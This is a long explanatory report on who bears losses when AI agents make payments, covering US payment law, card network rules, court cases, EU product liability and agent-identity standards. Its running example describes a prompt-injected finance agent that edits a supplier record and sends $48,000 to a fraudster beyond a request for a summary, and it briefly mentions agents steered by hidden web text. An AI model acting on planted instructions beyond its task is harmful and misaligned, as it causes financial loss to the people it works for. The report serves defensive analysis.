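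Section 4A-202 gives two ways for an order to count as the customer's. Minnesota's current version appears in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*. Under subsection (a), an order is the customer's if the customer authorised it or agency law binds the customer to it. Under subsection (b), an order counts as the customer's "whether or not authorized" if:

- the bank and the customer had agreed on a security procedure for verifying orders
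- the procedure was commercially reasonable
- the bank proves that it accepted the order in good faith, and complied with the procedure and with any recorded instructions from the customer about which orders to accept

Suppose the accounting system signs each payment order with a key that the bank gave Dana's employer, and the bank checks the signature. The employer would argue that nobody authorised the $48,000 payment, since Dana had asked only for a summary. The bank could answer that the employer put software in charge of payments and must accept the results, but it doesn't need to win that argument. Because the signature was valid, the order binds the employer under subsection (b) if the procedure was commercially reasonable.

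A judge decides whether a procedure was commercially reasonable by looking at the size, type and frequency of the customer's usual payments, what the customer asked for, what else the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. According to Adams and Reese's *Six Steps Banks Should Implement*, at least two courts have accepted dual control, in which one employee starts a payment and another releases it. A customer that refuses a reasonable procedure, chooses a weaker one and agrees in a record to be bound by it cannot later argue that the weaker one was inadequate.

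A thief stole $440,000 from a bank customer after one of the customer's employees fell for a phishing attack. In the 2014 appeal, *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth*, the court held that the bank's security procedure was commercially reasonable, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The customer had declined dual control, which requires two employees to approve each payment. An employer that accepts dual control but lets one AI assistant hold both employees' credentials could be in just as weak a position, because the bank would receive two valid approvals.

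Section 4A-203 gives the customer a way out. It can recover the money if it proves that neither of two kinds of person caused the order, "directly or indirectly". According to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*, these are:

1. anyone the customer ever entrusted with duties concerning payment orders or the security procedure
2. anyone who gained access to the customer's transmitting facilities, or who obtained information that helped breach the procedure from a source the customer controlled

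The finance agent is in neither group, because it is not a person. Dana is in the first group, and the bank could say she caused the payment indirectly by connecting the assistant. The fraudster is harder to place, because they never learned a password or held a key. The employer could therefore argue that they obtained neither access nor information. The bank would reply that someone who can make the employer's software send payments has access to the employer's transmitting facilities.

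The bank probably has the better argument, although the official comments assume that a fraudster needs confidential information from the customer's side or the bank's, and a prompt injection needs none. Under the same comments, customers are expected to supervise their employees and safeguard access to their payment systems, and this fraud happened entirely inside the employer's systems. Even a blameless customer cannot use the exception if the access came from its side. Complete records might clear Dana without helping her employer recover anything from the bank, because they would show that the order came through the employer's own software.

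The employer would have a much stronger claim if it had given the bank a list of approved accounts. A bank that pays an account outside the list has not followed the customer's instructions, so subsection (b) doesn't protect it. The finance agent also could not have edited that list, unlike the supplier record, which it edited three seconds before the payment.

If the bank owes a refund, it also owes interest. A customer that fails to take ordinary care to spot the payment and report it within a reasonable time, at most ninety days, loses the interest but still gets the refund. The employer that hears from its unpaid supplier after a month could still meet that deadline.

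A different rule, section 4A-205, applies if an agent makes an honest mistake, such as paying a genuine invoice twice. The employer bears the loss unless it had agreed with the bank on a procedure for detecting such errors, followed its own part, and can prove that the bank would have caught the duplicate by following the procedure too. The comments in the South Carolina Senate's journal give the example of a procedure that requires a unique number on every order. If the employer bears the loss, it has to ask the supplier for the money back.

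### When the account belongs to a consumer

Article 4A does not apply to transfers covered by the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the federal law that protects consumers' accounts. Suppose Dana also lets an assistant pay bills from her own checking account. Regulation E, which implements the Act, limits her liability for "unauthorized" transfers. She can be liable for one only if the bank has made certain disclosures (eCFR, *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*).

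A transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the means of access, such as a card or a code, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The official commentary, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, gives the example of a relative or co-worker who exceeds the authority given. The consumer is then "fully liable". (The CFPB is the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.)

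This fits a brother who borrows a debit card, but not an AI agent, because the rule concerns persons. Regulation E defines a person as a natural person or an organisation, according to the copy published by Lexaris, a legislation-tracking site. A court would have to decide which person initiated the transfer:

| Who initiated it | Result for Dana |
|---|---|
| Dana, using the agent as a tool | The transfer is not unauthorised, and she bears the loss |
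| The agent's supplier, to which she gave access | She bears the loss unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting its transfers |
| A fraudster who planted instructions | The transfer is probably unauthorised, and the limits on her liability apply |

The first two readings give the same result for an ordinary mistake. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an article by the law firm FBT Gibbons, describes an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at twice the price. The consumer had given it access and a general task, so the purchase may well count as authorised. The consumer also received a filter, which the bank could call a benefit.

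Dana's best argument relies on the third reading. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person making it obtained the means of access through fraud. A bank could object that the fraudster never obtained any means of access and only sent an email. That seems a poor reason to deny protection, since the fraudster gets the same money with less effort, but the wording allows the objection.

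Opinions differ on whether this uncertainty leaves banks or consumers more exposed. Lande (2026) warns in *New Reg E Liability* that agents could dramatically increase banks' liability. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, suggests that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. Both could be right, since banks might pay for transfers caused by prompt injection while consumers pay for their agents' bad purchases. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026.

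A record that names only Dana helps a bank less under the Act than under Article 4A. In a lawsuit over a consumer's liability, the Act makes the bank prove that the transfer was authorised, and a theft would leave the same record. Dana can also protect herself by telling the bank directly when she stops using an agent, because disconnecting it in the supplier's app does not notify the bank.

### Card networks and regulators in 2026

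Card networks also write their own rules for payments. These rules traditionally distinguish payments that a cardholder initiates, in person or online, from those a merchant initiates later under an earlier agreement, such as a subscription. According to FBT Gibbons, a payment by an agent that waits two weeks for a price to drop and then picks a shop fits neither category.

Visa's published rules go furthest. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that Visa requires companies that let users order through agents to register and to establish a "defensible chain of authorization", including by verifying the user's instruction. According to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability*, Visa's October 2026 rules make the cardholder responsible for what a registered provider's agent does, but include no dispute procedure for agents. These rules cannot remove consumers' rights under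 the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which does not allow contracts to waive them, so making the cardholder responsible matters more for purchases that the law already treats as authorised.

In April 2026, American Express launched what The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* calls the first agent purchase protection from a card scheme. TechRound reports that American Express promised to cover mistaken purchases made through registered agents. Chargeflow notes that the promise protects cardholders but does not specify how merchants are treated. In an ordinary dispute over an online card payment, the merchant pays unless it wins the dispute or authentication shifts the fraud loss to the cardholder's bank.

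The UK is still deciding what the rules should be. In March, the Financial Conduct Authority said it would consider whether regulation must change to support payments by agents (Payment Expert, 2026). The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published in July, asks whether the provisions on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, thinks the core issue is when an agent's payment exceeds the payer's authority.

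Who bears the loss will be hard to decide for businesses whose agents have standing instructions. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* gives the example of an agent told to pay every supplier invoice that matches an approved purchase order. If a fraudster changes the account number on a matching invoice, the agent pays the fraudster even though it followed its instructions.

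### Signed payment mandates

One response is to have the user sign a statement of what the agent may buy. The usual check on an online card payment may involve texting the cardholder a code, which an agent often cannot receive. The signed statement could let the agent pay and give the merchant and the bank evidence that the user permitted the purchase.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses two cryptographically signed documents. An Intent Mandate records what the user wants and the limits on it when the agent will shop alone. A Cart Mandate covers a specific purchase.

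Suppose Dana signs an Intent Mandate for a replacement water filter costing up to $40. Her agent then makes one of these purchases:

| Purchase | What the mandate would prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The right filter for $80 | The agent exceeded the limit | Whether the merchant, the bank or the agent's supplier pays |
| The wrong filter for $38 | The price was within the limit | Whether "replacement water filter" meant a particular model |
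| The right filter for $39 because of hidden text on a shop's page | The purchase was within the limits | Whether Dana would have chosen a cheaper shop |
| A filter listed in a Cart Mandate she signed | She approved that item and price | Whether she noticed that it was the wrong model |

The mandate is most useful in the first case, where a payment system could refuse the purchase before any money moves. In the second and third, it could weaken Dana's position, because the merchant can produce her signature on terms the purchase satisfies. Resolving a dispute over those purchases would require evidence of what she originally asked for and why the agent chose as it did. TinyFish, an AI company, points out in its newsletter that existing dispute systems don't collect this evidence.

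The card networks' schemes have similar strengths and weaknesses. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol combines signed evidence that Visa has approved the agent with signed evidence of the consumer it is linked to and the payment details it is using. FBT Gibbons describes this trail as "non-repudiable evidence for the merchant". A merchant could use it to rebut a cardholder who denied using an agent, but not one who complained that the agent had bought the wrong thing.

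Visa also promotes passkeys, login keys that a person usually unlocks with a fingerprint or face. Visa claims passkeys link each agent payment to a verified user and "their explicit instruction". How much that link proves depends on how specific the instruction was and whether the user unlocked the key for that purchase.

If an agent exceeds its mandate, network rules or the law must still determine how the cardholder, the merchant, the bank and the agent's supplier share the loss. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes that division as largely unresolved beyond straightforward fraud. Some payment methods also have no refund procedure. For example, Coinbase's x402 protocol lets an agent pay instantly in stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, but it has no equivalent of the chargebacks that reverse card payments. Even if the mandate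 proved that such a payment was wrong, the payer could be unable to recover the money.

### Claims against Dana and her employer

If the bank doesn't have to refund the $48,000, the employer might blame Dana. In a negligence claim, it would have to show that she owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the loss. Dana didn't make the payment, although the log makes her look responsible for it. The main question is whether she was careless five weeks earlier, when she connected the assistant and accepted a scope that included payments.

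Her defense would depend on what the employer had told her. It would be weaker if the employer had forbidden staff to connect assistants to the accounting system. If the employer had approved the assistant and given her no way to limit its access, it was at least as careless as she was. Some US states also restrict employers from deducting such losses from wages.

Outsiders are more likely to sue the employer. An employer is generally liable for an employee's negligence in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This claim requires a careless employee, which a program cannot be, and a record naming Dana makes Dana the obvious candidate. The employer is also liable for its own carelessness, such as giving an agent access to payments without any approval step. Proving that requires evidence about how the employer set up and supervised its agents, which the employer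 holds.

Courts are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses between strangers. An outsider therefore has a stronger claim if it dealt directly with the employer and relied on what the employer said. Jake Moffatt, an airline passenger who won an early case about a company's chatbot, was in this position.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two tickets for $1,630.36 and applied within the week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

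Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance, and resulting damage. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, found all five and awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

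Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

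The evidence each side produced decided much of the case. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, so nobody could dispute what the chatbot had told him. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but did not produce them, so that defence failed. The airline also gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, and Rivers inferred that such evidence would not have helped its case. A company that cannot produce its agent's records may face the same inference.

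The ruling is a small-claims decision, so it does not bind other courts. It concerned a chatbot that gave information, but the reasoning would extend easily to an agent that writes to customers. In the earlier example of an assistant that emails customers a fraudster's bank details, the employer could hardly disown the message by blaming the software. A customer would still have to prove that the employer was careless and that it was reasonable to rely on the message, and someone told to pay a new account has more reason to be suspicious than Moffatt had.

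### California's bar on blaming the AI

California has barred a similar defence by statute. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted through Assembly Bill 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section took effect at the start of 2026.

Even with California's ban on the autonomous AI defense, a claimant must still prove negligence or another legal wrong to hold anyone liable. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill quotes one rule that could apply, the state's general duty to use "ordinary care or skill". Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and point to the fault of others. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

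If Dana's employer sued the company that built the finance agent, that company could not defend itself by saying the agent decided on its own to pay. It could still argue that the fraudster's email caused the loss, that the employer had issued a token with far too much scope, and that Dana had accepted it. It would have more trouble arguing that nobody could have foreseen prompt injection, since security agencies had been publishing warnings about it. The section also covers those who use AI, so the employer could not use the agent's autonomy as a defense if a customer sued it.

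A record that names only Dana creates a different obstacle, which the section does not remove. The employer has to show that the builder's agent was involved before the builder needs any defence, and the builder could deny it and point to the log.

### The builder and the model's developer

The employer's first claim against the agent's builder would normally be for breach of contract. If the builder had promised that the agent would ask before making payments, and the agent did not ask, the employer would need to prove only the promise, the breach and the loss. But many contracts disclaim such promises or cap damages.

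To prove negligence, the employer would need evidence that a reasonable builder would have acted differently. It might point out that nothing checked whether Dana had asked for a payment, or that the agent accepted a supplier's new bank details from an email. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit left open the related question of a vendor's tort liability.

A claim against the model's developer is harder still. The employer may have no contract with the developer, which can argue that no current model resists every injection and that the builder should have designed the agent with that in mind. The employer could reply that some models resist injections far better than others, as Mellafe Zuvic's tests found, but that argument may work better against the builder, which chose the model.

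Product liability does not require proof of carelessness. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises the EU's product liability rules for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. One of its recitals treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. A claimant must prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

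Dana's employer could not use the Directive to recover the $48,000, even if the whole case took place in Europe. The Directive covers only harm to natural persons, and only three kinds: death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. It covers financial losses only if they result from one of these. Under the Directive, a consumer whose agent sends money to a thief therefore cannot claim for the money alone, and a company in PocketOS's position could not claim for its production database.

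The Directive could help a person whose agent deletes the family photos from their cloud storage. The storage service's log may show only that the account's owner deleted them. The owner must first present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a conversation in which they asked the agent to sort the photos. The court can then order the builder to disclose its own logs. If the builder refuses, the court must presume the product was defective, though the builder may rebut this. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the owner shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

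An attacker's contribution does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so an agent's builder could not reduce a claim by showing that a stranger had planted the instruction to delete the photos. The owner's own fault can reduce the manufacturer's liability. The developer of a defective model built into the agent can be liable alongside the builder, unless the fault lay in the agent's design or the builder's instructions. A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, which would be difficult with a known problem like prompt injection. Contract terms cannot exclude any of this liability to the injured person.

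### The accounting system and the fraudster

The supplier of the accounting system can answer most claims by pointing to the log, which shows that the system received a valid token whose scope allowed payments. To succeed, the employer would need to show that the system failed to apply a restriction the supplier had promised to enforce, such as a spending limit or a rule that agents may not release payments. If the token had included the agent's name and the supplier had agreed to apply separate rules to agents, the same payment could count against the supplier. More information about who is acting can therefore increase a service's exposure to claims, which may make some services reluctant to accept that information.

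The fraudster is liable for the whole loss under almost any legal theory, including fraud, but the claimant has to identify them and find the money. According to the UCC's official comments, a bank's right to recover from a dishonest recipient "may not be worth very much", though prompt notice sometimes helps. Dana's name in the log doesn't protect the fraudster, because investigators can also trace the receiving account. The employer can still lose several days if its investigators start by questioning Dana.

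### Vendors' terms and the cheapest precaution

Contracts often determine who bears the loss before any of these theories apply. For example, the terms for Visa's B2B Payment Controls, which let companies restrict how their cards are used, exclude Visa's liability for "any failure of authorization controls to block or allow a card transaction". The terms are not specific to AI, but a company that relied on those controls to contain an agent would bear the loss if they failed.

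Suppliers have reasonable arguments for such terms. The customer chooses the agent's task and permissions, and the supplier usually can't tell whether the customer wants a particular payment. A supplier that insured every payment would have to charge much more, and some customers might become careless if the supplier always covered their losses.

The main argument against them is that the loss should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to do so. American courts sometimes use a related test for negligence, under which failing to take a precaution is careless if

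B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. Suppose that each customer of the finance agent has a 2% chance per year of losing $48,000 to a prompt injection. The expected loss is 0.02 × $48,000 = $960 a year. With invented costs, and assuming that each precaution would prevent the whole loss, the comparison might look like this:

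| Precaution | Yearly cost per customer | Worth taking? |
|---|---|---|
| The builder makes the agent ask a person before paying a changed account | $20 | Yes |
| The employer limits the assistant to reading invoices | $100 | Yes |
| The bank telephones the employer about every new account | $3,000 | No |

On these figures, the builder should bear the loss. It can make the change once for all its customers, while each employer has to discover the danger for itself. But if its terms put the whole loss on customers, the builder saves $20 by doing nothing, unless customers know enough to choose a safer product. The result would change if the builder already offered the approval step and the employer had switched it off.

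Article 4A uses some of this reasoning. The official comments make banks responsible for offering reasonable security procedures because banks usually decide which procedures are available and can best judge them, while customers must guard access on their own side. But Article 4A divides the loss only between the bank and the customer. To recover anything from the company that built the agent, the employer has to bring a separate claim under a contract that company probably wrote.

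## Giving the agent an identity of its own

The builder of the finance agent can deny that its software made the $48,000 payment, because the accounting system's log has no name for the agent. An agent identity would supply one. It is a security principal that belongs to the agent and is distinct from any person's account. It has five parts, which might look like this for the finance agent:

| Part | Purpose | Finance agent |
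|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Names the agent in tokens and logs | spiffe://company.example/finance-agent |
| Credential | Proves that the sender controls the identifier | A private key, and a certificate that expires after an hour |
| Permissions | Limit what the agent may do | Read invoices and prepare payments, but not release them |
| Owner | Answers for the agent | Priya, Dana's manager |
| Life cycle | Sets when the identity begins, changes and ends | Created on 1 September 2026, reviewed every quarter, removed when Priya's team stops using the agent |

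The identifier proves nothing on its own, because any program can send it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a credential that cryptographically ties the agent to its identifier. This IETF draft, by engineers from OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Okta and other companies, calls static API keys an "antipattern" for agents and forbids giving the language model access to any credential. The software around the model holds the key and sends the request, so a prompt injection cannot trick the model into revealing the key.

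An agent can have its own identity without having its own permissions. When the finance agent works for Dana, it can use part of her authority. If it also checks for duplicate invoices every night without a request from anyone, it needs its own permissions for that job.

Companies need to manage an agent's identity throughout its life cycle because agents are easy to create and easy to forget. Booth and colleagues suggest using SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), an existing standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across several systems. After removing an agent, a company should also retire its identifier. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) forbids reassigning an identifier that an auditor may still need, since the new agent could be blamed for the old one's payments.

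A company could turn a shared service account into an agent identity by reserving it for one agent and naming an owner. An application ID is not enough, because it stays the same across runs. A model name is even less specific, because many companies' agents use the same model. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that two deployments of the same model can behave differently. An agent can also switch to a new model and keep its identity.

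Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities. That is lower than the 36% in the Cloud Security Alliance survey described earlier, but either way most organisations do not yet do this.

### What the identifier identifies

The IETF's November session on OAuth's client identifiers weighed two things that an identifier could refer to, the software and one running copy of it. For an agent there are at least four candidates:

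| What the identifier names | Example | Question it helps answer | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software | finance-agent | Has the company approved this program? | Rarely |
| A configuration | finance-agent 2.3, with a particular model and system prompt | Did Tuesday's update cause the problem? | With each update |
| A running instance | finance-agent-run-8841 | Which copy made the payment, and which one should we stop? | Each time a copy starts |
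| A task | "Summarise the unpaid invoices" | Was the payment part of the job? | With each request |

Sub-agents that run for only seconds are the hardest case. Suppose the assistant starts a sub-agent to read one email, and the sub-agent shuts down four seconds later. If the identifier names only the software, an investigator cannot distinguish this sub-agent from hundreds of others. The company could register each one as a new application, but it would soon have too many registrations to manage. *Client Instances Are Actors, Not New Clients*, a blog post by McGuinness, estimates that 1,000 agents starting five sub-agents a day would need about 1.8 million registrations a year.

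McGuinness proposes registering the application once and identifying each running instance in its tokens. In the post's hypothetical theft, a supplier's planning agent copies 80,000 customer records while working for a user called Alice. The log shows Alice's name and the application's ID, but the supplier runs thousands of copies and cannot tell which one was responsible, so it may have to shut down the application for every customer. If the token had also identified the sub-agent and its parent, the supplier could have stopped only the copy responsible.

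The configuration is harder to identify. McGuinness's draft has optional fields for the platform an agent runs on, its main model and its runtime environment, but none for its system prompt, the standing instructions its developer gives the model. The model field can also mislead, because an agent may send some work to other models without changing the field. Otsuka and colleagues list a hash of the system prompt as one way to identify a configuration. In Dana's case that hash would have matched, because the fraudster's instructions arrived in an email and left the system prompt unchanged.

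In McGuinness's draft, an "instance" can be a session, the execution of a task or a running program. Two companies could therefore both follow the draft while one used a new identifier for every request and the other kept the same identifier all day. Dana's employer would do better with a new identifier for each request, because it could then trace the payment to her request for a summary.

That would still not limit the agent to what she asked for. Kasselman and colleagues call the task a "mission" and expect the agent to work out which permissions it needs before asking for them, but they leave the method for doing so out of scope. This step should have turned "summarise the unpaid invoices" into permission to read invoices and nothing more.

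Flanagan argues that a service dealing with a sub-agent may not need all this detail, and can sometimes check an agent's authority without learning which person granted it. Dana's employer could reduce the privacy risk described earlier by keeping the instance and task in its own records and telling outside companies only what they need to approve a request.

### Workload identity

Large companies run thousands of workloads, such as web servers and nightly billing jobs, and need to tell them apart without giving each one a password. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely used set of specifications for doing this. An IETF working group called WIMSE is developing more general standards along the same lines. At Dana's company, SPIFFE could work like this:

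1. The company names the group of systems it controls, called a trust domain, "company.example". It sets a rule that the approved finance-agent software, running on a particular server, gets the identifier "spiffe://company.example/finance-agent".
2. When the agent starts, the identity software gathers evidence about it, such as which machine it is running on, and compares this with the rule.
3. If the evidence fits, the identity software issues a short-lived credential that ties the identifier to a new cryptographic key.
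4. The agent presents the credential to the accounting system and proves that it holds the private key.
5. Before the credential expires, the identity software checks the agent again and issues a new one.

A thief who copied the credential could not use it without the private key, although SPIFFE also offers a bearer credential that lacks this protection. The agent can prove that it holds the key either when it opens a connection or in each message. Proof in each message is more reliable if a proxy sits between the agent and the accounting system, because the proxy may end the agent's connection and open its own.

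Kasselman argued at a WIMSE meeting in June 2026 that agents are workloads and that their designers are "not starting from scratch". According to the minutes, IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), most speakers supported working on the draft. But Yaron Sheffer compared it to a "shopping list of standards" and found it unclear where WIMSE's role ended and OAuth's began. Justin Richer, a chair of the group, asked what it means for an agent to look like a workload. The finance agent on the company's server clearly looks like one. An agent that clicks buttons in Dana's browser fits that description less well, because it can reach the accounting system with her cookie without presenting a credential of its own.

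*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out another limit of SPIFFE, which identifies the running machine or container but not the model inside it or how that model behaves. The finance agent would have passed every check on the morning of the fraud because it was the approved software on the right server.

A workload credential also doesn't identify Dana, so Kasselman and colleagues combine workload identity with OAuth. The agent uses its workload credential to log in to the authorization server, which issues an access token that identifies the agent in the "client_id" claim and Dana in the "sub" claim.

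### OAuth drafts that identify the actor

The actor profile, a draft from April by McGuinness, identifies the agent in the "act" claim instead of "client_id", since one application can run many agents. It also labels the actor's type. The labels come from IETF's *OAuth Entity Profiles* (2026), a separate draft whose categories include users, services and AI agents. With McGuinness's instance draft added, the token for Dana's payment could look like this:

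```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "accounting-system",
  "client_id": "finance-agent",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "iss": "https://agents.company.example",
    "sub": "https://agents.company.example/run-8841",
    "sub_profile": "ai_agent client_instance"
  },
  "cnf": { "jkt": "9aBQ..." },
  "scope": "invoices.read suppliers.edit payments.release"
}
```

The "cnf" claim identifies the cryptographic key that the sender must hold. The agent gets the token in four steps:

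1. The run creates a key pair when it starts.
2. An attester, usually the software that manages the company's agents, signs a statement that this key belongs to run 8841 of the finance agent.
3. The run sends the statement to the authorization server and proves that it holds the private key.
4. The server checks that it accepts this attester for the finance agent, and issues a token that works only with that key.

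A sub-agent needs its own statement from the attester, and its token still lists the agent that started it. A compromised agent therefore cannot hide its involvement by handing the work to a sub-agent.

The result depends heavily on the attester. If it gives several runs the same identifier, readers of the log again cannot tell them apart, and the authorization server cannot detect this. McGuinness distinguishes three kinds of statement: those made by the platform that runs the agent, those backed by evidence from secure hardware, and those made by an independent party. The first kind is the easiest to set up, but in a lawsuit against the agent's supplier, it would amount to the supplier vouching for itself.

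Stolen logins also remain a problem. Anyone with Dana's login for the agent platform could start a new agent under her account and get a genuine statement for it. The log would then identify the run correctly, even though Dana never started it.

### Carrying identity to another company

Suppose Dana's employer rents its accounting system from another company, which runs its own authorization server. The OAuth working group is drafting a specification for this case, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, which is a narrower version of the exchange between two companies' servers described earlier. As Kasselman and colleagues explain, it starts from the signed statement of identity that her employer's server issues when Dana logs in. The finance agent exchanges that statement for a grant and presents the grant to the accounting company's server, so Dana doesn't have to log in again.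 Companies typically use this method for business software they have set up for their staff.

According to McGuinness, the draft leaves later specifications to define how servers should check an agent's identity and put it in the "act" claim. Without those rules, the grant reliably carries Dana's identity to the other company but may not carry the agent's. The actor profile is meant to provide them.

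### Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials

Each of these routes depends on a server that issues identities or tokens. Ramil and colleagues argue that this suits agents poorly, because people can copy or retire them very quickly on platforms that do not trust each other. They prefer decentralised identifiers (DIDs), which an agent's operator can create without asking a central authority. Agents can combine these with verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that the holder can show to anyone. If Dana's employer used both to let an agent order from a new supplier, the steps would be:

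1. The employer generates a key pair for the agent and creates a DID from the public key.
2. It publishes a document under that DID containing the public key, often on a blockchain.
3. It signs a credential stating that this DID belongs to its purchasing agent, which may place orders of up to $5,000 until 31 December.
4. The agent shows the credential to the supplier and signs a message with its private key.
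5. The supplier checks both signatures, the limits and whether the employer has cancelled the credential.

The supplier can check the signatures without contacting the employer each time. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a response to NIST's request for views, argues that OAuth and SPIFFE do not fully provide this kind of portable permission. It also recommends giving each agent a long-lived identity, with separate permissions that expire after a task or session. SpruceID sells credential software, but separating identity from permissions is sensible whatever technology a company chooses.

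Even with DIDs, companies still need the initial trust in each other described earlier. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid DIDs, so a fraudster could create one and use it to sign an equally well-formed credential.

Some identity engineers see little need for DIDs. At a July 2025 meeting of the OAuth working group, several speakers wanted to keep them out of a draft for one verifiable credential format (IETF, 2025). Andy Barlow thought DIDs would make the draft more complex and confusing, and another speaker considered ordinary certificates "perfectly good". A company can therefore adopt verifiable credentials without adopting DIDs.

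Ramil and colleagues also want an agent's identity to include a hash of its model and measurements of its behaviour over time, so others can detect if somebody secretly swaps the model. Dana's employer would struggle to produce the hash if it rented the model from a provider. The hash would not have revealed the fraud, because nobody had changed the model.

### Dana's log under each route

Suppose the accounting system recorded all the identity information it received. Its entry for the $48,000 payment would depend on the route:

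| Route | Entry in the "User" column | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Workload identity alone | company.example/finance-agent | Dana, and which run |
| Workload identity with OAuth | finance-agent, for Dana | Which run |
| McGuinness's drafts | AI agent run-8841, started from the assistant's run-5120, for Dana | What Dana asked for |
| Identity-assertion grant alone | Dana of company.example, through the application finance-agent | Which run, and whether a person was operating the application |
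| DID and verifiable credential | did:example:4kq9, authorised by company.example | Dana, unless the credential names her |

The third entry would help an investigator most, because it leads to the assistant's run and from there to the fraudster's email. It also requires the most work. Both agents need attested identities, the authorization server has to preserve the chain between them, and the accounting system has to read and store that chain.

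### What companies can buy

Many companies already keep their staff's accounts in a commercial directory such as Microsoft's Entra ID, which also registers applications. According to McGuinness's post, Word, Excel, Outlook and other Office programs share a small set of registrations across millions of devices. Microsoft tells the copies apart using its own signals, such as device IDs, but the OAuth token has no standard field for identifying the copy, so other companies cannot rely on those signals.

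Newer products handle different parts of an agent's identity. Otsuka and colleagues describe Saviynt as a single platform for managing people's accounts, machine identities and privileged accounts. It can help a company decide who may create an agent and when to remove the agent, but it relies on the agent already having a trustworthy identity. HashiCorp's Vault 1.21 can issue SPIFFE identities to running programs.

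Otsuka and colleagues found that such products use incompatible credential formats and handle delegation differently. Dana's employer could therefore buy its finance agent an identity that works inside the company but that the company's bank doesn't recognize.

### Standards, drafts and votes

The technologies in this section differ greatly in how settled they are:

| Status | Examples |
|---|---|
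| Published standards and specifications | OAuth 2.0, token exchange, SCIM, SPIFFE, DIDs and verifiable credentials |
| Drafts adopted by an IETF working group | WIMSE's credentials, the framework by Kasselman and colleagues, the identity-assertion grant |
| Drafts submitted by individuals | McGuinness's actor and instance profiles, *OAuth Entity Profiles* |
| Products | Entra ID, Saviynt, Vault |

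A company can give an agent a workload identity today using published specifications, but a standard way to identify a single run in an OAuth token is still a proposal. WIMSE's credential format was in its working group's final round of comments in July, according to IETF meeting notes. By September, the group had adopted the framework by Kasselman and colleagues, which describes how to combine existing standards and defines no new protocol.

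There are also many proposals. In June, George Fletcher told the OAuth group there was "too much for one person to read", according to IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026). A company that builds on an individual draft now may have to rebuild if the group chooses a different one.

NIST is approaching the problem from the user's side. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues asked what information an agent's identity must include, whether the identity should last or change with each task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisations. It also asked how to link an agent's actions to a person's authorisation. NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk on 10 November. The next step is a demonstration project at NIST's cybersecurity centre.

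Booth and colleagues plan to build example systems from commercial products and publish a practice guide. They want to start with agents inside organisations and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The guide could help Dana's employer with its finance agent, but it would not cover how a supplier should treat an unknown company's agent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of NIST, has a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative, which Otsuka and colleagues date to February 2026.

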